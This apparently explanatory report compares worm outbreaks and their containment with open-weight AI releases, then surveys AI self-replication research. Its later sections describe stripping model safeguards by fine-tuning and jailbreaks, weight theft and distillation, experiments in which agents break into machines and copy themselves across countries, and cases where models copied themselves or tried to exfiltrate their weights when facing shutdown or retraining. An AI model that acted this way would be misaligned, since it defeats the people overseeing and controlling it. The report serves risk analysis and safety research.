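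| Attempts per second by each infected machine | Goal after 24 hours | Address blocking | Content filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (similar to Code Red) | At most 1% infected | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 10 | At most 10% infected | 25 minutes | 3 hours |
| 100 | At most 10% infected | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | At most 10% infected | | 2 minutes |

*Internet Quarantine* also gives the 18 minutes for a goal of 1% at one point, but 10% fits the other figures better, because a worm ten times as fast should leave defenders a tenth of the three hours, or 18 minutes.

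The 20-minute limit for address blocking is the average time an infected machine took to find a vulnerable one. The simulated worm picked addresses at random from about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines, so it needed about 12,000 attempts to find one. At ten attempts a second, that takes 20 minutes. If defenders block each infected machine sooner than that, the worm's reproduction number stays below 1 and the outbreak dies out. By the same reasoning, defenders would have had to block each machine infected with Slammer within about nine seconds.

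Content filtering gives defenders more time than blocking addresses because a single pattern identifies every copy of the worm. The worm spreads freely until the filter is ready and then stops everywhere at once. This advantage disappears if the worm's code changes from copy to copy. In the extreme case, defenders would need a separate pattern for each infected machine, and filtering would work no better than blocking addresses.

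The results were much worse when only some networks took part. With content filtering and a two-hour reaction time, the worm infected over a quarter of vulnerable machines when 75% of customer networks filtered traffic at their borders, but less than 5% when the 40 best-connected networks filtered it. Those 40 were mostly large internet providers, and most traffic passes through them. Filtering by the 100 best-connected networks covered 99.7% of the routes between networks. A worm making 100 attempts a second still spread through the remaining routes fast enough to infect at least 18% of vulnerable machines, however quickly the defenders reacted.

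These figures do not carry over directly to today's internet, because many computers now sit behind routers and firewalls that reject uninvited connections, and the simulated worm chose its targets at random. But the relation between how fast a worm spreads and how quickly defenders must respond should hold much more widely. According to a proposal discussed in *Internet Quarantine*, slowing each machine's outgoing connections could make a worm spread up to ten times more slowly. The growth would still be exponential, so defenders would gain time but still need a way to stop the worm.

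Later researchers tried to automate the first response to a worm. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi's *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (2005) models a worm as a branching process, in which each infected machine produces a random number of new infections, and uses the model to design an automatic defence that would stop a worm in its early stages. Such a defence has to be running before the outbreak on enough of the network to be effective, which requires cooperation between organisations as well as good software.

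### The leak of EternalBlue

Two of the most damaging worms of 2017 used EternalBlue, a leaked hacking tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had built around a flaw in Windows. Schneier writes in *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* that the US government, most likely the NSA, found the flaw sometime before 2014. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) quotes a Washington Post account of officials who worried about "the widespread havoc it could wreak if it ever got loose". Some discussed whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw, but according to Techdirt, the agency did so only when it could no longer prevent the tool from becoming public.

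Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017 for the Windows flaw that the EternalBlue exploit uses. A group that called itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit on 14 April. The WannaCry worm began using it 28 days later, and NotPetya did so on 27 June.

Nobody could recall EternalBlue once it was online, just as Microsoft could not recall WizardLM 2. But the tool worked only against computers that still had the flaw, so every patched machine made it less useful. Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared such leaks to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The leak was worse than a missile theft in that anyone could copy EternalBlue for free, but less serious in that owners could make their computers immune to it by installing an update.

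The government kept some flaws secret because it could use them to gather intelligence. Schneier cites the NSA director's figure that the agency disclosed 91% of the flaws it found, but a single flaw in the remaining 9% was enough for both worms. The percentage matters much less than how widely the vulnerable software is used and how much damage a leaked tool could do.

Earlier disclosure would have given computer owners years to install the patch, instead of the 59 days they had before WannaCry. It's hard to know how many would have installed it in that time, since Slammer's victims had about six months to install a patch and hadn't done so.

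### WannaCry and the kill switch

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. It struck on Friday 12 May 2017 and affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the UK public spending watchdog's review of the attack's effect on the National Health Service (NHS) in England. That evening a security researcher activated a kill switch in the worm, which stopped it from locking more machines. STV News' *Basic IT security 'could have prevented' NHS cyber attack* reported that he did so by accident.

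The accident came at a good time, because the NHS had never rehearsed its plan for such an attack locally. The attack began in the morning, but NHS England didn't declare a major incident until 4 pm or take charge as the single coordinator until 6:45 pm. Many hospitals couldn't use email, so staff shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were not infected but still reported disruption, for example because they had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution. They had not received central advice early enough to know what to do. These shutdowns may have prevented infections, but staff had to go back to pen and paper. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and five trusts sent emergency patients elsewhere.

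The kill switch contained the worm's damage without eradicating the worm. Another 21 trusts had machines that were contacting the web address linked to the switch, but the worm had not locked them. Some of these machines may have been infected after the researcher had disabled the worm's most harmful function.

WannaCry's kill switch worked because the worm's creators had put it there, and a later attacker could easily leave it out, so the case doesn't prove that defenders can stop a fast worm in a day. Patches and firewalls are better evidence that worms can be stopped. The National Audit Office found that every infected NHS organisation had unpatched or unsupported Windows systems, and that properly managed firewalls would have protected even those. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and for which a patch was available.

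### NotPetya and the damage beyond Ukraine

NotPetya looked like ransomware, but its operators had kept no record of the keys needed to unlock the files. They aimed to paralyse Ukrainian organisations. The White House blamed the Russian military and called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate".

*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) traces how NotPetya spread. The attackers first compromised accounting software that companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. The worm then spread from the Ukrainian offices of multinational companies into their networks elsewhere. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. Losses elsewhere were still very large. The eight listed companies studied in *Pirates without Borders* reported losses of about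 $1.8 billion in total, including $670 million at the drug company Merck and $300 million at the shipping company Maersk.

Their customers lost another $7.3 billion by a conservative estimate, four times as much as the companies themselves lost. These customers lost money because a supplier couldn't deliver, even if none of their own computers were infected, and those with few alternative suppliers lost the most. Having another supplier could contain this part of the damage, but disconnecting machines could not.

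Patching alone could not protect a company either, because NotPetya could enter through one unpatched computer, collect passwords there and use them to reach patched ones. The damage then depended heavily on the design of the company's network. Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days, while its staff handled most of the work by hand. The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated, which limited how far the worm could spread.

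### When patches end an outbreak

Patching a machine removes one possible victim and, if the worm chooses addresses at random, makes the remaining ones harder to find. If owners patch half of the vulnerable machines, N and β both fall by half. But the worm can still spread through the rest unless people clean or disconnect each infected machine before it infects another.

At Code Red's measured rate, they would have had about 37 minutes to do so. If owners had already patched 90% of the vulnerable machines, they would have had about six hours, and with 99% patched, about two and a half days. Patching can therefore slow a worm enough for people to keep up with it. With Slammer, even 99% patched would have given them only about 15 minutes, but only about 750 machines would have remained to infect.

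The difficulty is getting people to install the patch. Each day after the first outbreak, Moore, Shannon and claffy checked 10,000 of the machines that Code Red had infected. In the last week of July, the share with the patch rose by only about 1.5 percentage points a day, despite heavy news coverage and warnings that the worm would return on 1 August. The share rose from 32% to 64% only when the worm did return. Many of the unpatched machines seem to have been office computers that people switched off in the evening, and their users probably didn't know they were running a web server. Patching also varied widely by country. By 14 August, about 66% of the surveyed machines in the United Kingdom had the patch, compared with 13% in China.

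Some machines never get a patch. Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared in November 2008, infected millions of computers even though Microsoft had released a patch the month before. Security companies, researchers and internet registries together blocked many of the web addresses through which its operators could send it instructions. This limited what the operators could do with the infected machines but did not remove the worm. Researchers were still finding hundreds of thousands of infected computers years later. Some belonged to people who didn't know their computers were infected, and others ran old equipment that nobody maintained.

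In other cases there is no flaw for a patch to fix. In September 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm, a public registry where programmers download packages of JavaScript code. It stole developers' login credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. The worm affected hundreds of packages, and each infected version came from an account that the registry's operators had good reason to trust.

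GitHub, which owns npm, could remove the infected packages from the registry for everyone, an advantage that nobody had against Slammer or Conficker. But it could not clean the computers that had already installed them, and the stolen credentials kept working until someone cancelled or replaced them. In November 2025 a new version of the worm spread through hundreds more packages.

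## What can no longer be taken back once model weights are public?

Like GitHub with the infected npm packages, AI developers can act on what they host but not on copies other people hold. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its hosted models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user. Fable 5 therefore went offline worldwide. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic had restored global access by 1 July. Anthropic also made Fable 5 fall back to another model, Opus 4.8, for some routine tasks, including coding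 and debugging (RANE, 2026).

Later that month the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3. If a government had ordered Moonshot to withdraw K3 the next day, the company could have shut down its own service, but everyone who had downloaded the files would still have had them.

### The lost means of control

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, list what a provider can do with a model it hosts, and point out that each of these powers is lost for every downloaded copy. A few weaker substitutes remain:

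| Power over a hosted model | For a downloaded copy | What partly replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor use and investigate abuse | The developer sees nothing | Complaints, searches of public sites, abuse of similar hosted models |
| Limit how much each user can do | Only the holder's hardware sets a limit | The cost of that hardware |
| Revoke a user's access | Impossible | Legal action against holders the developer can identify |
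| Update the model or its filters | Works only if the holder installs the update | A corrected version and a public warning |
| Withdraw the model | Impossible | Takedowns at large download sites |

Some of these powers pass to other companies. A company that rents out access to K3 can monitor its customers and close their accounts. But a customer who loses an account can go to another company or run the model on a private machine, where nobody monitors its use.

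Flaws in public models are hard to correct even when no one intends harm. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn that many applications may depend on the same few open models and share their flaws until whoever maintains each application installs a correction. The warning carries some weight because Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself, developed the framework with the safety organisation Concordia AI.

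Developers can also publish filters with the weights to block harmful requests and answers. These help a company that wants a safe product, but anyone else can switch them off.

Safeguards on hosted models can fail too. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can sometimes override safeguards through a provider's own fine-tuning service, which trains the model further on a smaller set of examples. But when a model is hosted, the provider can still act after a safeguard fails.

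Researchers are working on ways to trace open-weight models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes marks in the weights that identify a model and statistical tests of whether two models share an origin. These methods could help an investigator work out which model a criminal used, but they would not stop anyone from using it.

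### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, under a noncommercial licence. About a week later someone posted the files on BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. Meta sent takedown requests for copies on sites such as GitHub. Those sites could remove what they hosted, but BitTorrent had no central server that anyone could shut down. In July Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, under a licence that also allowed most commercial uses.

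Meta chose who received LLaMA, so its control depended on every recipient keeping the weights private. Tse and colleagues recommend gated downloads as one option for models with intermediate risks. The LLaMA leak suggests that gated downloads can keep out casual users and delay wider access, but a developer shouldn't rely on them to keep a dangerous capability private.

Licences have a similar weakness. A licence can deter a company with a reputation and assets to lose, since the developer can find it and sue, but it does little against an anonymous user or a foreign army. The Centre for Future Generations gives the example of Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

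Takedowns also depend on someone recognising the file. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find the models that break their rules. Modified open-weight image models have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### How long do built-in safeguards last?

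Once a developer can no longer monitor or withdraw a model, it has to rely mostly on the refusals and limits it trained into the weights. Safeguard durability is how well these survive when someone who has the weights modifies the model.

Refusals tend not to last, because a model that refuses to answer usually still has the knowledge. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters for less than $200 of computing. Researchers who have tried to build more durable safeguards often report that these survive hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other teams tested such safeguards, the best lasted only several hundred steps, each a small adjustment of the weights usually based on several examples. Fine-tuning on ordinary data also sometimes weakens refusals unintentionally.

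### OpenAI's worst-case test

If refusals won't last, the developer needs to know what the model can do without them. OpenAI tried to find out before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the part of a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make one version of gpt-oss that no longer refused requests, and others that were as capable as possible in biology or in attacking computers.

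The version without refusals complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. In one biology test, which used long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The version trained for biology scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20%, which testing the released model alone would not have shown.

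The modified model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below the "High" threshold in its safety framework. The modified model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it was roughly level with o3 on average, and about three to five points ahead of the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

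The extra training did little to improve the model's ability to attack computers. The researchers trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, but the improvement on professional-level puzzles was within the margin of error. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of them. That many attempts may be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would attract attention on a live system. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 ever succeeded without hints.

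According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach "High" in either area even after this training. OpenAI then released the model.

This was a serious test, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported one like it. The comparison with other open models was also cautious, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give those models the same hostile training and so probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they assumed an attacker who had only basic tools and did not try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had removed from the training data, and most of the tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous work.

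The verdict also describes what people could get out of gpt-oss in 2025. Anyone who kept the files can combine them with better methods and tools as these appear. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes machine-learning professor David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If OpenAI learns that it misjudged gpt-oss, it can't withdraw the model. According to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

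### Models that never learned

Developers might do better to remove dangerous material before training starts, because a model can't provide information it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training some 6.9-billion-parameter models on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the targeted topics and did about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

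The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after ordinary training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not give the filtered models this knowledge, but it quickly undid one of the competing safeguards.

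These results come from multiple-choice biology questions, which only roughly measure whether a model could help with a real attack. On the original test, a model could also score 46% just by choosing the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed questions that other models could guess and added a version that did not show the choices together.

The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost around $100 at a rental price of $3 per processor-hour. The experiment therefore shows only that filtering can withstand a cheap attack. A government or a large company could spend thousands of times as much, and might have better training material too.

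A filtered model can also use information supplied at run time. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each one. The filtered models did well. A second safeguard, which disrupted the model's handling of the topic, prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person could read easily found information without the model's help. This is a fair point about one fact in one document, but it is less convincing for a novice who has to find twenty technical papers, notice where they disagree and turn them into a plan. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody has directly tested whether large models that lack knowledge of a subject are worse at such work than models that have it.

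How well filtering works in larger models is also unclear. For gpt-oss, OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources. Wallace and colleagues saw no effect when they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model trained without this reduction. But half of the material may be enough to learn from, and the two models probably differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak evidence about thorough filtering. Filtering probably works best where dangerous knowledge is separate from useful knowledge. The ability to attack computers would be much harder to remove, because defenders use many of the same skills.

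### A challenge to the filtering result

In October 2026 Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested two of the Deep Ignorance models. They fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on biology questions for 293 steps. They then repeated the attack after a cheap technical change that left each model's answers as they were but altered how quickly it learned. The table gives average scores from three runs:

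| Model | Score on the questions used in training | Score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original form | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original form | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Before the change, the filtered model scored about 15 points lower than the unfiltered one on new questions. After the change, this gap shrank to six points, and on the training questions it disappeared. Although nobody had removed any knowledge from the unfiltered model, slowing it down made it look about as resistant as the original filtered one.

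Rosati and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a model's knowledge at release and its speed of learning are separate properties, so a developer can't guarantee slow relearning just by showing that the information is gone. They constructed a simple model that contains no information about a task but learns it in a single step.

Their experiment doesn't quite establish their conclusion that filtering may add little or no resistance. The filtered model still did somewhat worse on new questions, and with only three runs and a good deal of variation between them, the remaining six-point gap could be real or due to chance. The attack was also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. But the retest does undermine filtering as a guarantee. Measuring how long a model resists one attack doesn't tell a developer how long it will resist a different one, which may succeed much sooner. Since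 the developer can't repair released copies, it would be unwise to publish a model that is safe only if such a safeguard holds.

### Downloading a model and running it

The hardware needed to run the largest models still limits who can misuse them. On its website, Kimi, Moonshot announced K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised the full weights by 27 July. *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026) confirmed their release on that date, eleven days after the announcement. The download is 1.56 terabytes (TechNews, *月之暗面公開 Kimi K3 模型權重，成本效益高衝擊美國閉源陣營*, 2026), more than many laptops can store.

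Running a model is harder than storing its files, because to run at a useful speed it has to fit into the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computing for AI. K3's weights alone would fill twelve accelerators with 141 gigabytes of memory each, and the recommended minimum is 64. At $3 per accelerator-hour, 64 accelerators would cost about $4,600 a day. That is too much for most hobbyists, but a company or a well-funded criminal group could afford it for long enough to do harm.

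Most people who want to use K3 don't need their own hardware. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) reported that six inference platforms outside China supported the model on the day of its release. Renting access this way means using a hosted model again, so the hardware barrier matters most for people who want to use K3 without being monitored.

Getting a large public model without its safeguards is likely to become easier over time, partly because people can divide the work. Tse and colleagues expect that users with few resources won't have to modify the model themselves, because a skilled team can remove its safeguards once and publish the result.

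People also make smaller versions by storing each weight with less precision or by training a small model to imitate the large one. Within days of the LLaMA leak, programmers had its smallest version running on a laptop. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, yet Wallace and colleagues found that it performed about as well on general benchmarks as o4-mini, which OpenAI had introduced as a hosted model four months earlier. A smaller version usually loses some ability, so it might lose a dangerous skill, but nobody can be sure in advance that it will, and people can keep trying with the same weights for years.

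Hardware also improves. If the number of accelerators that K3 needs halved every year, it would fall from 64 to eight in three years. The developer can't slow this down. A hosted model doesn't become harder to withdraw as chips get cheaper.

### Theft and distillation

A developer that never publishes its weights can still have them stolen, and it would then have no more control over the stolen copy than over a public download. The consequences may differ at first, because a thief who wants an advantage has good reason not to share the weights. There might be only one extra copy, held by a government or a competitor, but the developer may not know it exists.

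The size of the weight files helps defenders somewhat. A thief could copy K3's 1.56 terabytes in about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If the machines storing the weights could send out only one megabit per second, the theft would take 144 days, and staff would have a much better chance of noticing it.

Another idea is to publish most of a model and keep the rest on the developer's server, so that nobody can run the model without permission. Casper and colleagues doubt that this would work. In research on small models, attackers could easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and researchers don't understand well how much harder this would be with a large model.

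Distillation, which trains a new model on the outputs of another, requires no access to the original model's weights. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples they had generated with a hosted OpenAI model. They spent less than $600, and the new model, Alpaca, followed simple instructions in much the same way as OpenAI's. It did not acquire everything the larger model could do, and copying a style of answering is much easier than copying expertise.

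While someone is collecting a hosted model's outputs to train another model, the provider can still look for suspicious patterns, limit requests and close accounts. Once they have the outputs, closing their account can't prevent the training, and the new model may lack the original's safeguards. If its owner then publishes the weights, anyone can download a capability that the first developer had offered only through a hosted service.

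In July 2026 companies argued publicly about how far to restrict distillation. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) defends it as a widely used way to improve and test models. Its signatories want targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction, not sweeping restrictions on the technique. Three days later, Anthropic called for an end to "industrial-scale distillation". Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to hosted models and many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open ones. The letter doesn't include measurements of how much capability distillation transfers, which would help settle how far restrictions need to go.

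### Which benefits depend on giving up control?

The letter had 25 signatories when Fortune (2026) reported on it, and 235 by the time Willison (2026) wrote *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories accept that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but argue that open weights are still worth having because they make AI cheaper and more widely available, increase competition, and let organisations keep their data and adapt models to their own needs. They also expect more people to find and fix flaws. They point out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. Tse and colleagues add two other benefits of open weights, which are research on the inner workings of models and better service for speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect.

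Some of these benefits exist only because the developer has given up control, while others need much less:

| Benefit | What it requires | Could a developer offer it and still be able to withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Private and offline use | Running the model where the developer can't observe it | Hardly |
| Independence from any one provider | Certainty that nobody can cut off access | No |
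| Repeatable research | The exact same version, for years | Only while the developer keeps it running |
| Competition between hosts | Several companies running the same model | Partly, through contracts |
| Outside scrutiny and safety research | Access to the weights | Largely, for approved researchers |
| Adaptation to languages and tasks | Further training | Largely, through a fine-tuning service |
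| Better cyber defence | Capable models on defenders' own systems | Partly, for selected defenders |

During the Fable 5 shutdown, customers around the world lost access to a model for more than two weeks because of a dispute between its developer and one government. A hospital or ministry that had built its work on downloaded weights would not have had this problem. For such users, the main attraction of downloaded weights is that the developer cannot withdraw them.

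Researchers need to see inside a model to scrutinize it, but they don't need everyone else to have that access too. A developer could give them access under an agreement. It would then choose its own critics, and it could end the agreement. Open release avoids both problems, but the research doesn't require the loss of control that comes with it.

The argument about defence is the hardest to judge. The signatories say that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. This is somewhat persuasive in cybersecurity, because a defender who finds a flaw can repair it. Zhang replies that a defender has to guard every route, while an attacker needs only one to succeed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries more about biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone make a dangerous virus but a defence could take years. Anthropic asks for safety tests of all sufficiently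 capable models, open and closed, but doesn't want to ban open weights.

Developers can keep some of the advantages of hosting for a while by releasing a model in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI let selected security partners test GLM-5.3, then offered a hosted version, and published the weights last, after safety evaluations. Moonshot hosted K3 for eleven days before publishing its weights, and could still have decided to withhold them during that time. OpenAI needed about three days to recognise that its GPT-4o update was sycophantic, so eleven days may be enough to notice a fault that affects millions of conversations. Deliberate misuse is much less likely to show up in that time, because anyone planning it could wait to download the weights.

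## Could an AI system keep itself running and spreading without human help?

Whoever downloads an open-weight model has to find and pay for a computer to run it on, and restart it when it crashes. A system capable of autonomous replication would obtain computers, copy itself to them and keep itself running without human help. Switching off one copy would leave the others running.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, broke this ability into parts in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The agent would have to make money, use it to obtain computing power, install itself on new machines, and notice when a plan has failed and try another. METR didn't require the agent to steal its own weights, because the agent might already have access to them. If the model is hosted, the agent would first have to steal the weights, but it can download an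 open-weight model from public sites as easily as a person can.

The agent then needs machines with enough accelerator memory. It can rent them, which requires a steady income and often an identity check, or break into someone else's, which is free but gives the owner a reason to remove the agent. It also has to survive restarts, closed accounts and clean-ups, and find another method whenever defenders block the one it was using. Failure at any of these steps could end the spread.

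### Testing the steps one at a time

In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, 20 groups of tasks that test these steps separately. The tasks cover obtaining money, computers and model weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 15 of the 20 groups, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

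AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the tasks over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had success rates above 60% by the summer of 2025. The models did best at simplified versions of the early steps, such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying time on a cloud provider's machines. They did worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

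An agent can score well on each separate step and still have a low chance of completing all of them. If it had a 60% chance at each of five steps, and only one attempt at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. Retrying would improve those odds, but in the real world a failed attempt may alert someone.

### The Fudan experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether a system could copy itself from start to finish. Their first study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), reported success in more than half of the trials with two models. In a larger follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues gave 32 models the same general-purpose agent software, told each system to replicate itself without explaining how, and ran ten trials with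 each. They counted a trial as a success only if the copy was running separately and answering requests.

Of the 32 AI systems that Pan and colleagues tested, 11 copied themselves without human help. Success rates rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion. They mainly chose open-weight models because a copied agent that relies on a hosted model still stops when the provider switches the model off.

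The usual objection is that copying files is the easy part. Pan and colleagues defined the task as copying to a machine that the system could already reach, so it didn't have to find, rent or break into one. They reply that the agent also had to discover which software was missing, install it and start a working service. That is more than copying files, but it is routine work for a system administrator, and a person could write a script to do it. The experiments provide little evidence about whether an agent could get or keep a machine that belongs to someone else.

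Pan and colleagues also recorded some successes in harder settings. In one, the system came across signs that people planned to shut it down while it was working on an unrelated task, and it copied itself without being explicitly told to. These cases show that such behaviour can occur, but not how often.

### Breaking in and then copying

In May 2026 Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether AI agents could also break into the machine they copied a model to. They gave each agent the address of a machine running a deliberately flawed web application. The agent had to find the flaw, gain control of the machine, copy a model and its agent software there, and get the copy to answer requests. The hosted Claude and GPT models couldn't copy their own weights, so they copied those of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B.

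| Model | Runs in which the agent did not refuse | Working copy, as a share of those runs | Working copy, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 47 of 124 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 of 59 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 of 40 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 of 50 | 0% | 0% |
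| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 of 82 | 33% | 15% |

Air and colleagues emphasise the rates without refusals. This makes sense for open-weight models, because their refusals are easy to remove. The most striking result is the rise from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

Breaking in was easier than the rest of the task. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, but most of those runs failed later, when it was handing over the copying job or moving the files.

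Air and colleagues then tried a chain of machines, starting with one prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. The model broke into a machine in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy reached a fourth machine in India. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The researchers ended the experiment there, although the last copy was still able to continue. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such a chain would work. In separate tests where each copy had to launch the next attack itself, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 2 of 32 runs.

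Each target had one simple flaw, no defensive software, and login details stored where the agent could find them. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly as saying of the study, "They are testing in environments that are like soft jelly." He expected much less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring. An expert interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considered the threat less urgent for now than ransomware or stolen passwords.

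Air and colleagues accept most of this. They think the main bottleneck would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable accelerators, and they didn't test whether an agent could find them. Few servers on the public internet have such accelerators. A worm like Code Red could run on any machine with the right flaw, but a copy of Qwen3.5-122B needs about 119 gigabytes of storage and two expensive chips.

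### Ability and inclination

These experiments measured whether a system could replicate when told to. There is less evidence that one would try without being told. Air and colleagues note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. Researchers have provoked attempts in artificial settings. In one experiment, they trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, versus 0.5% in the comparison group. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a newer test, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the services an agent has set up, to see whether the agent replicates in response.

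Whether a model is inclined to replicate hardly matters for deliberate misuse, because a criminal can instruct it to spread, just as Palisade instructed its agent. That makes it harder to defend OpenAI's decision to give replication a low priority by moving it to a research category that doesn't hold up releases.

### When would a population of copies grow?

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers what might happen if AI agents outside anyone's control acquired resources and evaded shutdown. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a very large population. It argued that they could earn large sums through fraud, get around the checks on buying AI chips, and spread their machines over many hidden sites so that the authorities would find only some of them.

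Whether this would work depends on the reproduction number, which here means the average number of new running copies that each copy starts before someone shuts it down. For copies that rent their machines, a simple version is:

R = (e − c) / (s × d)

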